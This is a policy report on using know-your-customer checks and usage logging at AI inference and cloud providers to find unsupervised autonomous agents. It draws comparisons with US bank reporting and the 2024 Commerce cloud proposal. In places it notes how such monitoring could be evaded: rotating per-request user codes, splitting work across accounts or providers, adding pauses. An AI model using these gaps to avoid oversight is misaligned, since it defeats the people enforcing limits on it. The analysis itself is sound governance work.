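# Know-your-customer rules and usage logging at AI inference providers as a way to enforce limits on autonomous AI

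## How AI inference is sold and what each provider can see

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules and usage logging at AI companies are a proposed way to enforce legal limits on autonomous AI. If a law prohibited some kinds of AI agent from running without enough human direction, enforcing it would require finding those agents. An agent is software that its owner can start from a laptop or a rented server anywhere, but it needs a model, and most people reach the strongest models by paying a company that runs them. Under the proposal, those companies would identify their customers, keep records of what the customers send, and search the records for signs of a prohibited agent. The phrase "know your customer" comes from banking, where the law has long required similar checks against money laundering.

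Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Training sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. An inference provider runs a model and sells access to it, usually through an API, a software interface that customers' programs call. The provider bills API use by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. The French developer Mistral charges $0.70 per million tokens that its model Mistral Large 4 reads and $2.10 per million that it writes (Mistral 2026).

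An agent is a model that a program connects to tools and runs in a loop, so that it takes many steps towards a goal. The model produces only text, so other software has to read that text and act on it. This software usually belongs to the customer.

### One request, from the user to the data centre

A bookkeeper might ask an assistant app to chase the month's unpaid invoices. The app is a wrapper, which passes the user's requests to a model. The firm that sells it has no model of its own, only an account with an inference provider. The wrapper sends the provider the bookkeeper's instruction, some standing instructions of its own, and a list of tools the model may call, such as one that searches her mailbox and one that sends a message. The provider runs the model on its own machines or on machines rented from a cloud provider. The provider then returns a tool call, a short piece of structured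 text that names a tool and gives its inputs. If the call is for a mailbox search, the wrapper carries out the search, adds the result to the conversation and sends a new request. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or somebody stops it, so a single task can produce hundreds of requests.

The API for Anthropic's Claude models is stateless by default, according to the company's documentation. The wrapper has to send the whole conversation again with every request, including tool calls, so a late request in a long task contains most of the task's history. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of millions of interactions with its models, reports that the company has "no reliable way" to link such requests together for customers of its public API. Part of the reason may be that the customer assembles the history and, according to the documentation,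 can include replies that the model never gave. An agent can also split its work among several subagents, each with its own conversation. Anthropic is testing a feature that keeps the conversation on its servers, which would explicitly link the requests, but a thread expires five minutes after the last request, and the company deletes it within an hour of its last use. Anthropic can follow a piece of work from start to finish in Claude Code, its own coding agent, because it built the loop as well as the model.

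Access to a model is often resold by another company, in which case the provider sees the reseller's accounts but not the people behind them. Identifiers for end users partly solve this problem. In *Safety best practices*, OpenAI asks wrappers to attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a stable code for each end user, made by hashing a username or email address (turning it into a string from which the original cannot easily be recovered). Vercel, whose gateway passes requests on to models, gives its customers similar advice and tells them to leave out any personal information. The provider can then block one abusive user without cutting off the rest of the app. However, it still doesn't learn who the user is, and OpenAI recommends the identifier but doesn't require it. A wrapper that wanted to hide a user's activity could also send a new code with every request.

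The cloud provider is at the bottom of the chain. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses interviews and the privacy policies of large and small firms to list what cloud providers collect. They hold names, billing addresses, card details and network addresses, much of which a customer can fake. They also know which hardware the customer rented and for how long, which is very hard to fake because the bill depends on it. They can see power draw and network load, but their services are designed so that they can't see the customer's code and data.

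The table sets out the ordinary arrangement, in which a wrapper buys from an inference provider that rents its machines.

| | Wrapper or reseller | Inference provider | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | The end user's, if it asks; often only an email address | The wrapper's; for the end user, at most a code | The inference provider's |
| Prompt content | Everything the user types | Everything the wrapper sends; afterwards, only what the provider stores | Normally none |
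| Tool calls | The call, the action and the result | The call, and any result the wrapper sends back | Normally none |
| Volume | Per end user | Per account, or per code where the wrapper supplies one | Hardware hours, power and network load for the whole service |
| Payment | From the end user | From the wrapper | From the inference provider |
| Whether a person checks the actions | Only if the checking happens inside its product | Only so far as the transcript gives signs of it | No |

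No single type of provider in the table has all the information. The wrapper comes closest, but it also has the least reason to report its customers. Some companies span more than one column. Google, for example, sells access to its own models from its own data centres. When a user installs an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the trained parameters) on rented hardware, there is no provider in the middle column.

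### Identification, logs and pattern analysis

The proposal combines three tools with different purposes. Customer identification links an account to a person or company that can be held responsible for it. With a verified name, a provider can refuse someone it has already banned, and an investigator knows whom to question. The provider can't tell from the name what the account is doing, and if the customer is a wrapper, the name is the wrapper's and not that of the person using it.

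Heim and colleagues think that cloud companies could verify identities well enough, and a 2024 US proposal would have required this for foreign customers. They are optimistic because they have in mind customers who rent enough hardware to train a leading model. There are few enough of these that a cloud company could use the "enhanced due diligence" that banks use and commission an intelligence report on each. Their definition of a compute provider excludes services that sell access to a ready-made model, though they think their measures could still help there. The owner of a single agent looks like any other small customer, so checks meant to reach that owner would have to cover nearly everyone. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) report in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, that critics have judged know-your-customer duties for cloud companies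 incompatible with privacy rules.

Retained logs are mostly useful after an incident. In record keeping, as Heim and colleagues use the term, the provider stores data without actively searching it, and an investigator who later has a reason to look can work out what happened and who was responsible. How much the investigator can find depends on what the provider kept. Metadata alone (account, time, volume, network address) might show that an account sent a request every few seconds for a month, which is consistent with either an agent or a busy help desk. A log of content would show the instructions and tool calls, but not what happened outside the provider's systems. Anthropic saw agents ordering cryptocurrency trades but could not tell whether the trades went through, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts in its traffic were security tests. Under a zero-data-retention agreement,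 the provider agrees not to keep a customer's prompts and outputs after answering, so there is no stored content to examine.

Usage-pattern analysis means searching logs or live traffic for signs of a particular kind of use. Anthropic's study shows what a provider can currently learn from it. The researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls at random from the public API and had Claude judge each one in context, scoring risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. Claude judged that 80% of the calls came from agents with some kind of safeguard, such as restricted permissions, that 73% appeared to have a person in the loop, and that 0.8% were irreversible.

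The 73% estimate of human involvement could be too high or too low. When the researchers checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no human was involved, but it sometimes found a human where there was none, so they treat their estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. However, a person may also review an agent's work later, in a system that Anthropic cannot see, in which case some of the other 27% had supervision too. This uncertainty is tolerable in a survey of how people use agents, but it would make the classification weak evidence for closing somebody's account.

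Goemans and colleagues consider the same kind of search at the level of the cloud, where software would watch for unusual surges of inference. They doubt that the surges would stand out, and think the tools look most promising together. If a classifier flagged dangerous content and computing use jumped at the same time, the provider would inspect the raw logs, unless the activity fit the known business of a verified customer. Their examples are pathogen development and the search for software vulnerabilities, which are subjects a classifier can look for. The approach is harder to apply to a lack of supervision, which isn't tied to any subject. An agent that breaks a rule requiring human direction may be doing work as ordinary as the bookkeeper's invoices.

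### What a law might prohibit

A prohibited autonomous deployment would be an agent running with less human direction than some law allows. Whether a deployment is prohibited would then depend on how the law measures direction, and the published definitions differ considerably.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues make the most direct case for a limit on autonomy in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They argue that risks to people grow as people hand over more control, and they prefer semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control. Their scale of autonomy has five levels. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second level, the model picks between paths in the program; at the third, it chooses a tool and its inputs; and at the fourth, it decides whether to take another step. At the highest, it writes and runs new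 code. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) takes the same position in its title.

Read literally, that top level covers ordinary coding assistants, which are built to write and run code. In the body of the paper, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints", and the definition's legal effect depends almost entirely on how those three words are interpreted. An assistant that runs its code inside a sealed test environment is under a constraint, but the inference provider sees only the code it sends out and may not know whether the environment is sealed.

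Under other definitions, no current system is fully autonomous. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, includes a scale on which a fully autonomous system performs all tasks without oversight or control, and it states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. A statute that banned "fully autonomous agents" without defining the term could therefore apply to much of the software industry or to nobody.

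Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, measure autonomy by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. This seems closer to what a legislator would care about. But they treat the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability, so two deployments could send a provider identical traffic even though a person approves each action in one and only watches in the other. They suggest using their scale to issue autonomy certificates, which would at least give the provider a document to check when the traffic doesn't show the user's role.

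*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) sorts agents into levels by what an organisation allows them to do. At the third level, an agent carries out multi-step work under supervision, and people can interrupt and reverse it. At the fourth, it pursues open-ended work towards human goals within fixed constraints, and at the fifth it holds delegated authority. The paper predicts that most real applications will stay within the first three levels, so a ban on the fourth level and above would spare most businesses. But the boundary between the third and fourth levels is whether somebody supervises the agent while it runs (the last row of the table above).

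Anthropic's data from Claude Code count against trying to avoid this difficulty by requiring a person to approve every action. Newer users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. They have moved from approving actions to watching the agent, and under an approval rule many of them would count as absent. Anthropic concludes that governments should not mandate approval of each action, though it sells the product and has an interest in that conclusion. The figures also come almost entirely from programming, where mistakes are comparatively easy to spot, but they still show that approval clicks are a poor measure of attention.

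None of these works is a law, and the main AI statutes in the United States and the European Union contain no such ban. Goemans and colleagues note that many regulatory efforts, including those of the EU, California and New York, have focused on the decisions of companies that develop the most advanced models. The EU's AI Act prohibits some practices, such as social scoring, and will require human oversight of high-risk systems once those duties apply. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Neither law prohibits an agent merely because nobody is directing it. Another jurisdiction may have a narrower ban, but in the US and the EU, prohibited autonomous deployment is still a hypothetical category.

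### Why computing totals do not give an agent away

Total computation is a natural measure for limits on training. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations (single multiplications or additions). A run of that size is hard to hide from the owner of the machines. According to Heim and colleagues, such a run in 2024 used tens of thousands of specialised chips, with a fairly constant load and little traffic with the outside world. The workloads that concern them cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

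An agent is far smaller, and a current model shows by how much. Mistral Large 4 has about a trillion parameters but uses only a fraction of them for any one token. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, gave the active part as 49 billion at the preview in October 2026, and Mistral's documentation now gives 52 billion. Each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so either figure comes to about 10¹¹ operations. Let an agent write 100 tokens a second without a pause for a year:

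- 100 tokens × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10⁹ tokens
- 3 × 10⁹ tokens × 10¹¹ operations ≈ 3 × 10²⁰ operations
- 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁰) ≈ 300,000

The agent would need some 300,000 years to reach the threshold. At Mistral's list price its year of writing would cost about $6,600.

This leaves out the tokens that agents read, which far outnumber those they write because each request includes the history. If every request carries 100,000 tokens of history and returns 500, the model reads 200 tokens for each one it writes. The year's total then rises to about 6 × 10²², and the gap shrinks to a factor of roughly 1,500. Long inputs also require more computation per token, since the model has to relate each token to everything that came before. Allowing another factor of ten for that still leaves a gap of about 150. In practice, providers avoid much of the work by storing intermediate results for the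 repeated part of the input, which is presumably why Mistral charges a tenth of the normal price for cached input.

A single task uses even less compute. Mistral plots coding agents' average consumption in millions of tokens per task. On the simple count, a task that used ten million tokens would take about 10¹⁸ operations, so a hundred million such tasks would equal one reportable training run.

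The pattern of computing use doesn't help much either. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that told AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but the researchers had mostly run those workloads themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and even a 5% error rate may be too high when the consequence is a report to a regulator. Such methods could let a cloud company tell large-scale training from large-scale inference, but they would not pick out one customer's agent from the thousands of conversations that an inference provider serves on the same chips. For inference, Heim and colleagues expect the amount of computing to track how many copies of a model are running and how fast, so the total might expose a customer who operates a very large fleet on hardware of its own. To find a single agent, somebody has to look at the account and at what passes through it.

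## Bank reporting, the model for know-your-customer rules

Know-your-customer rules for AI are modeled on the Bank Secrecy Act, a 1970 US law that requires banks to keep records and report on their customers so that investigators can find laundered money. Congress has extended the law several times, notably in 2001 and 2020. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, administers it and collects the reports in a database that police and tax investigators can search. The system has run for more than fifty years, so there is some evidence on how well it works and what it costs.

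### How the system works

When a restaurant owner opens a bank account, the bank must verify her identity. It must also carry out due diligence, which means learning enough about her business to judge the risk and keeping that information current. Most institutions also have to train their staff, put someone in charge of compliance and arrange independent audits, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) from GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

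If the owner deposits more than $10,000 in cash in one day, the bank must file a currency transaction report, even if nothing looks wrong. The form has 57 fields, including names, addresses and taxpayer numbers. If an employee carries the money to the bank, the report covers both the employee and the restaurant. The bank must also add up smaller deposits it knows belong to the same customer, including those made at different branches on the same day.

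A bank files a suspicious activity report when it judges that a transaction might point to money laundering, tax evasion or another crime. According to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, the minimum amount is $5,000 or $25,000, depending on the suspected violation and whether the bank can identify a suspect, and there is no minimum for abuse by the bank's own staff. The law requires banks to keep certain records for five years.

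The owner might try to avoid a cash report by depositing $9,000 on Monday and another $9,000 on Tuesday. Splitting deposits for this purpose is called structuring. It is a federal crime, and the bank has to report it as suspicious. Banks recorded more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023, according to GAO.

Banks also file many unnecessary reports. The law lets them exempt some low-risk business customers from cash reports, but large and regional banks told GAO that they rarely do so because an exemption takes more time, costs more and carries a greater compliance risk than filing. Over-reporting is the safe choice for banks, since an unnecessary report only adds paperwork, while penalties can be large. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal year 2025, on TD Bank among others.

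### What the reports have produced

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports. Government users searched the database more than 63.9 million times. The FBI arrested 5,957 people "tied to" the reports, and 2,795 FBI subjects tied to them were convicted. FinCEN does not separate cases where a report led investigators to the suspect from cases where it only supplied an address later.

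The tax authority's criminal investigators do make this distinction. According to the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026), 11.7% of the investigations they opened in fiscal year 2025 began with a report, while 88.6% had at least one report associated with the main subject. The second figure is hard to interpret without a comparison group, because many law-abiding business owners have reports on file too. Cash reports named nearly 11 million business customers in 2023 alone.

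FinCEN also surveyed about 1,400 users of its search tool, and 91% said the data were valuable for detecting and deterring crime. FinCEN cautions in a footnote that low response rates may make the results less useful. GAO's survey was better designed because it went to all 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access to the database, and 197 replied. GAO estimates that 96% of agencies used cash reports and 91% considered them important. The agencies don't pay to produce the reports they benefit from, which is a reason to be cautious about their enthusiasm. But an estimated 90% said they could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% said this would have been about as efficient. Cash reports make up three quarters of all filings, yet they seem replaceable for most agencies.

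GAO also found that law enforcement had used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4% of the 167 million cash reports that institutions filed from 2014 to 2023. Agencies that download the data also have their own systems, and including most of these gives a figure below 3% for 2023 alone. The measure can overcount, because an investigator who downloads a batch of 5,000 reports may read only one, and it can undercount, because reading the summary on the results page leaves no trace. The low share shows that the government collects a great deal of information about people it never investigates, but it doesn't show that the reports are useless, since people rarely open most of what is in an archive.

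It is much harder to say how much criminal money the system intercepts. FinCEN runs a programme that helps victims of online fraud recover their money. In fiscal year 2025, it received reports of $362.6 million in stolen funds. Its partners froze half of this, and victims got back $95.5 million. The programme starts from known thefts, so its results are little guide to how well the system detects crime. For IRS cases with linked reports, seizures averaged $799 million over fiscal years 2023 to 2025, but some of those seizures would have happened anyway. Turning these sums into a share of criminal money would require an estimate of how much criminals launder in total, and any error in that estimate would carry over into the share.

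### The Cato Institute's argument against applying this to AI

In November 2026, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published an argument against broad know-your-customer rules for AI. Cato divides the case for such rules into eight premises. It accepts the starting premise that Americans are normally free to do business and decide what records to keep, and disputes the other seven. Its example is a law requiring an AI company to question customers who do cyber-related work and keep their logs for at least 30 days.

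One premise of know-your-customer rules is that some transactions carry a higher risk of crime. Cato replies that regulators would struggle to separate dangerous cyber work from routine work and would probably cover both. A second premise is that nothing else would reduce the risk enough. Cato names three alternatives (heavier penalties, better-funded investigators and stronger security practices) and says nobody has tested them rigorously. This is a fair point, but heavier penalties only deter people who expect to be caught, and identification is one way of catching them.

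Cato uses the banking record to question the premise that enforcement requires knowing more about the customer. Congress ordered the Treasury in 1994 to cut the number of cash reports by at least 30%, and found in 2001 that their volume was again interfering with law enforcement. Annual filings have since grown by about 62%, according to GAO. Cato expects AI companies, like banks, to flag every borderline customer for fear of penalties.

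Cato also argues that companies could not detect the risky transactions precisely. It imagines a security tester working for rural hospitals and a ransomware gang member sending a model the same prompt to map a network's exposed services. Only information about the users could tell them apart. Since this is also the best argument for identity checks, Cato's case depends on its further claim that criminals would lie about themselves. It thinks the rules would "filter for candor, more so than criminality", and that spreading work over several accounts or providers would be cheaper and harder to spot than structuring.

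Cato also disputes the premise that companies would collect only what they need and would not misuse it. It points out that the logs would record which firms were probing which systems, so a thief could use them as a list of targets. Researchers might also stop asking about security flaws if they knew the government could read their questions. Cato doubts the last two premises, that detection leads to enforcement and that enforcement benefits the public, because many offenders are abroad and agencies with few staff may pursue start-ups instead. It makes an exception for early access to the most capable systems, where a company deals with a few partners and can reasonably check exactly who they are.

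Most of these objections would apply more strongly to a ban on unsupervised agents, because a lack of supervision, unlike cyber work, isn't tied to a particular subject.

### Where the three figures come from

Cato's main evidence against the banking rules is a set of annual figures from its research fellow Nicholas Anthony. According to these figures, the rules led to $59 billion in costs and 28 million reports, but only 275 IRS investigations. The figures don't all cover the same year.

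The $59 billion comes from Forrester Consulting's *True Cost Of Financial Crime Compliance Study, 2023* (2023). LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, commissioned it. Forrester surveyed 160 managers in the United States and Canada and multiplied the average spending they reported in each country by the number of financial institutions there. About 62% of the respondents worked for institutions with assets of $10 billion or more, and all worked for institutions with at least $100 million. If the multiplication included the many smaller US institutions, the total is probably too high. The total also includes spending on financial crime beyond the Bank Secrecy Act, such as sanctions checks. But it leaves out the harm to customers whose banks close their accounts or leave their towns, as Anthony (2026) notes in his testimony to Congress, *Modernizing the BSA for Financial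 Crime in the 21st Century*.

The 28 million figure is FinCEN's total for fiscal year 2025, which was closer to 28.7 million. Most of these reports record cash transactions rather than suspicious activity. About 1.8 million are declarations of foreign accounts, which the account holders file themselves, so the total is not made up entirely of banks' reports on their customers.

The 275 is an estimate. The number of IRS investigations for 2025 was not yet available, so Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, averaged earlier years and assumed 2,631. He does not show the rest of the calculation, but the published percentages reproduce his result:

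- 2,631 investigations × 11.7% that began with any report ≈ 308
- 308 × 89.3% that began with a suspicious activity report ≈ 275

So the figure of 275 seems to leave out cases that began with a cash report or another form, although Anthony presents it as the total for all reports. Including them would only raise it to about 308. The figure also leaves out every agency other than the IRS, which is a much larger omission. The FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration and state police all use the database, and nobody has published how many of their cases began with a report. Anthony called the figure an estimate in his article, but ten days later he gave it to Congress without that caveat, which Cato's argument about AI also omits.

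The figures therefore can't be used to calculate a ratio of costs to results, but they do support the narrower criticism that FinCEN cannot show how often its reports start an investigation. Anthony told Congress that statistics required by the 2020 law were five years overdue.

### What defenders say

Anthony counts only the cases that a report started, because the law assumes that crime would go unnoticed without reports. If the reports mostly help after police already suspect someone, he argues, police should get a warrant for that person's records instead.

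Defenders think the later use matters too. House says in *Carole House testifies to House Financial Services Committee on modernizing illicit finance* that financial records let the government trace drug money, freeze the assets of people evading sanctions and recover what fraudsters have stolen. She wants privacy rules to limit who may see the records, "not that records cease to exist". Anthony's proposal also depends on banks keeping records, since a warrant is useless without them. The disagreement is over whether banks should send records to the government before anyone is under suspicion. GAO's survey suggests that many agencies would work less efficiently if banks stopped sending cash reports. An estimated 91% of agencies could have used ordinary bank records instead, but only 51% could have done so with similar efficiency.

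Another argument for bank reporting is that it deters crime. Officials at most of the agencies GAO interviewed said that criminals know about the cash reports and change their behaviour to avoid them. Many added that this exposes criminals in other ways, for example when a bank notices structuring. A deterrent effect is plausible, and counts of investigations would miss it. But the evidence for it is the opinion of people who use the reports, and GAO did not measure how much crime the reports prevent. The 900,000 structuring entries a year record banks' suspicions, not proven offences.

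Finally, defenders of the bank model can argue that better risk tiers would reduce the burden. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026), FinCEN proposed rules in April 2026 that would have banks focus more on higher-risk customers. A bill described in ABA Banking Journal's *House committee advances three ABA-backed bills* (2026) would raise the cash threshold to $30,000, and the Treasury is considering giving banks credit for having known a customer for a long time. These changes address a real problem, but banks can already exempt some low-risk customers and mostly choose not to. A tiered system for AI would have the same weakness unless the law protected providers that reasonably decided not to report someone.

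### Which parts would work for AI

A bank can automate the cash rule without knowing what the customer is doing, because the rule only requires adding up cash and comparing the total with $10,000. An agent's request is free text with no amount attached, and the total computing used is far too small to serve as one. A legislature could choose another quantity, such as hours of continuous activity. But a rule that reported every account active for 24 hours would catch customer-service systems and overnight data processing, and miss an unsupervised agent that finished its work in twenty minutes. Anyone could also avoid the rule by adding a pause. Automatic reports make up most of the reports banks file, but they have no useful equivalent for AI inference providers.

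Inference providers could file suspicion reports like those banks file, since the reports already depend on judgement, but providers would have less evidence to base them on. Anthony says the most common reasons for filing one are doubt about where money came from and cash amounts just below the reporting threshold. An agent's traffic has no counterpart to either.

One possible substitute is the customer's declared purpose. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) adapts the bank model to AI tools that design proteins. A research institution vouches for each user, software screens the outputs, and the company running the tool watches for activity that doesn't fit the stated research. A reviewer would let a vaccine researcher continue generating sequences that resemble influenza proteins, but would look further if someone who claims to study mitochondria did the same. This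 seems workable because such tools have few uses and most of their users belong to institutions. Feldman and colleagues contrast these tools with general-purpose language models. The traffic from an accounting firm's agent would fit the firm's declared purpose equally well whether or not anyone was supervising the agent.

Requiring customers to declare that a person supervises their agent could still have legal value. A provider often couldn't check the declaration, but an investigator who later found the agent running alone could prove that the customer had lied. Structuring laws similarly make it an offence in itself to split up transactions to avoid a bank report.

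Some less familiar parts of the bank system would work better for AI providers, because they start from a name rather than a pattern of activity. Investigators can ask banks, through FinCEN, whether they hold accounts for a particular suspect. In fiscal year 2025 they made 1,065 such requests about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses. AI providers could answer similar questions about a customer or a network address without reporting on everyone else. Banks may also share information with each other about suspected laundering, and the same permission would help AI providers notice when a banned customer moves from one provider to another.

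Under the Travel Rule, banks must also include the sender's details with many transfers. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* reports that the rule's threshold remains at $3,000. The nearest equivalent in AI is the optional user code that OpenAI asks wrappers to send. If the code were mandatory and investigators could trace it to a verified person, it would reach the end users whom identity checks on direct customers miss.

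Customer identification is the part of the bank rules that depends least on what a transaction looks like, so it carries over most easily to AI inference providers, though it would be expensive. An earlier GAO study of 11 banks' costs in 2018 found that checking customers' identities took 29% of compliance spending on average, slightly more than all the reporting.

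## The US proposal to make cloud companies identify foreign customers

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed know-your-customer rules for cloud companies. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American companies that rent out computers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report foreigners who used those computers to train very capable AI models.

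### From a hacking order to an AI rule

The proposal began as a measure against hacking. Foreign hackers were renting American servers to steal data, spy and attack infrastructure. When investigators got close, the hackers moved to another rented server and destroyed the evidence on the old one. Some bought access through foreign resellers that might not record who their customers were. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers.

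In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) then suggested using the order for AI. They started from a gap in US export controls, which restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China but still let Chinese companies rent the same chips through the cloud. They opposed a ban on renting, partly because it would push Chinese customers to build their own capacity. They preferred checks on anyone whose total computing passed a threshold, which they suggested setting at about the level used to train GPT-4, an OpenAI model whose training cost an estimated $50 million. The cloud company would get a warning as a customer reached, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off any customer who passed it without being identified.

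Egan and Heim also suggested that their scheme could be combined with Trump's order, with cloud companies making a light identity check on everyone the order covered and a thorough one on the few customers above the threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, was a partial step towards this. It told the department to require reports when foreigners trained large models, and to make foreign resellers of American cloud services check their customers too. The proposed rule carried out both orders.

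### What the rule would have required

If a developer in Brazil wanted to rent a small server from an American company, the rule would require the company to obtain his name, address, email, telephone number and payment details, and where he would use the server. The company would also record the network addresses from which he managed the account, with the date and time of each visit. The department left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be unduly burdensome. The company could choose how to verify his identity, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" that it knew who he was. If it couldn't, it would follow its written procedures on whether to refuse him, restrict his account or close it.

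For a corporate customer, the cloud company would also have to identify the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of the business or has substantial control over it. A foreigner therefore couldn't avoid the check just by setting up an American company.

Foreign customers are hard to distinguish from American ones. The proposed rule treats anyone located in the United States as a US person, whatever their nationality. A cloud company can't tell who is foreign without asking everyone, and the obvious way for a foreign hacker to avoid verification is to claim to be American. The rule would have required "reasonable due diligence" on such claims, and the Department of Commerce asked the public whether the information it listed would be enough to tell the two groups apart. If it wasn't, companies would probably have had to verify everyone.

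Companies would have kept these records for two years after the customer closed the account or last used it. The records would have shown who rented a server and when they logged in, but not what they did with it. The rule also had no general requirement to report suspicious activity, like the one banks have. The department only asked whether it should require companies to pass on "red flags", its term for patterns that might indicate hacking.

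The proposal dealt with monitoring of activity mainly through an exemption. A company could skip the identification programme if it persuaded the department that it had a good abuse-prevention programme. It would have to list red flags, look for them, and respond with steps ranging from contacting the customer to closing the account. Cooperating with police and joining a consortium that shared detection methods would help its case. The exemption is a better starting point than the main rule for finding prohibited agents, because it depends on what an account does and not on its owner's nationality. But the red flags were meant to indicate hacking, and an unsupervised agent that sends invoices would show none of them.

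The proposed rule would require resellers to check their customers' identities. American resellers would count as providers and could adopt the identification programme of the company they bought from. Foreign resellers would need a programme of the same standard. Their American supplier would have to certify that programme every year, give the department a copy within ten days of a request, and drop a reseller within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed its failings. The supplier would therefore be responsible for checks on people it never deals with, a responsibility that most AI inference providers don't have.

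Separately, a company would have 15 days to report once it knew that a foreign customer's transaction could result in a large model with capabilities useful for hacking. "Knowledge" included having reason to believe this, so a company couldn't escape the duty by avoiding the facts. The report would name the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the dates of the training run, the chips and the security precautions. In one of the department's examples, an American company is training a model for a foreign client and must report the deal once it realises that the model will be more capable than planned. The department left the exact technical conditions for later.

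The Secretary of Commerce could also have imposed "special measures" prohibiting or restricting accounts for particular foreigners, or for customers from a country where many people used American cloud services for hacking. The secretary would first have had to consult other departments, and cloud companies would have had at least 180 days to comply. That is slow for a problem that the department blamed on how quickly hackers change servers. Cloud companies could still close accounts on their own initiative. The power also depended on evidence of hacking, so, as Heim and colleagues point out, it gave the government no explicit way to stop a foreign customer from training a model that somebody might misuse later.

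The department estimated that the rule would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is so wide mostly because the department didn't know how many companies the rule would affect. The low figure assumes 25 cloud companies, some of which have already set up an identification programme. The high figure adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although the department thought most of them don't resell cloud services. Neither figure includes costs to foreign resellers or sales lost to foreign competitors. The department had no dollar estimate of the benefits, so nobody could use its analysis to decide whether the rule was worth the cost.

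In 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which contained the instruction behind the training reports and the checks by foreign resellers, the parts of the proposal written for AI. The identification programme and the special measures were written to address hacking and are based on his own order of 2021, which the revocation did not cover. A proposed rule has no legal force, and the department had expected to give companies up to a year to comply after publishing a final version.

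### The case for using cloud companies

Heim and colleagues make the fullest argument for having cloud companies help enforce AI rules. They compare cloud companies with airlines, which governments require to check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding to some people. A cloud company could similarly secure the models and data on its machines, record who used how much computing, verify what customers say about themselves and their work, and enforce the rules by restricting access.

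One argument for regulating cloud companies is that there are few of them to regulate. Four large providers dominate the market, according to the Department of Commerce, and each serves many AI developers. Another is that these companies can use their billing records to calculate the most computing a customer could have done. Heim and colleagues also want them to measure the rate of computing, because a developer might split one training run among several cloud companies to keep each total below the reporting threshold. A very high rate at one company could reveal the split even if the total there stayed low.

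The most persuasive argument is Egan and Heim's point that a cloud company can stop renting out a chip at any time, whereas the government can't recall a chip or control its use after it is sold. Heim and colleagues also suggest milder measures than closing an account, such as slowing a customer's access or limiting some kinds of work during an investigation, much as a bank holds a transaction for review.

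This power would be just as useful against an agent, and an inference provider could use it even more directly than a cloud company, because an agent can't take another step with the provider's model once the provider refuses its requests. The owner could switch to a different provider, but would have to find one and set up an account there. Before a provider can cut off an agent, though, it has to identify which account the agent is using, which is difficult.

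For large training runs, the customer's spending largely solves that problem. Egan and Heim expect most customers to fall far below the threshold and a few to fall far above it. An order worth tens of millions of dollars usually involves negotiations with a sales team, so the cloud company has met the customer before the work begins. An agent's owner, by contrast, may pay a few dollars by card. Egan and Heim's proposal covers model development but not inference, though they thought that overseeing inference might become useful later.

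### Objections from industry and privacy advocates

The department had already heard the main objections in 2021, when it asked for comments on how to carry out Trump's order and received 21 replies. Most commenters on verification supported it, and many wanted records kept across a wide range of services. But some thought the rule would fail because skilled hackers can get past identity checks. The bank-style investigations that Heim and colleagues recommend might catch them, but a cloud company could hardly afford to investigate a customer who rents a server for $5 a month.

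Many companies also worried about the cost, and some thought the threat of special measures would drive foreign customers to foreign competitors. In response, the Department of Commerce let each company design a programme to suit its size and risks, and offered the exemption. It refused to exempt small companies as a group, because hackers could have moved to them. Its reply on foreign competition was weaker, because requiring the secretary to consider whether a special measure put American companies at a significant disadvantage wouldn't help a company that lost customers who disliked the identity check itself.

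Egan and Heim take competition more seriously. They warn that if the United States acts alone, customers who care most about privacy may move to countries with looser rules, which could weaken American leadership in cloud computing over time. They propose an international agreement, backed if necessary by the threat of withholding American chips. That might work for training, which needs large data centres full of those chips. It would be much less effective against someone renting a small server to run an agent's software, since companies all over the world offer them.

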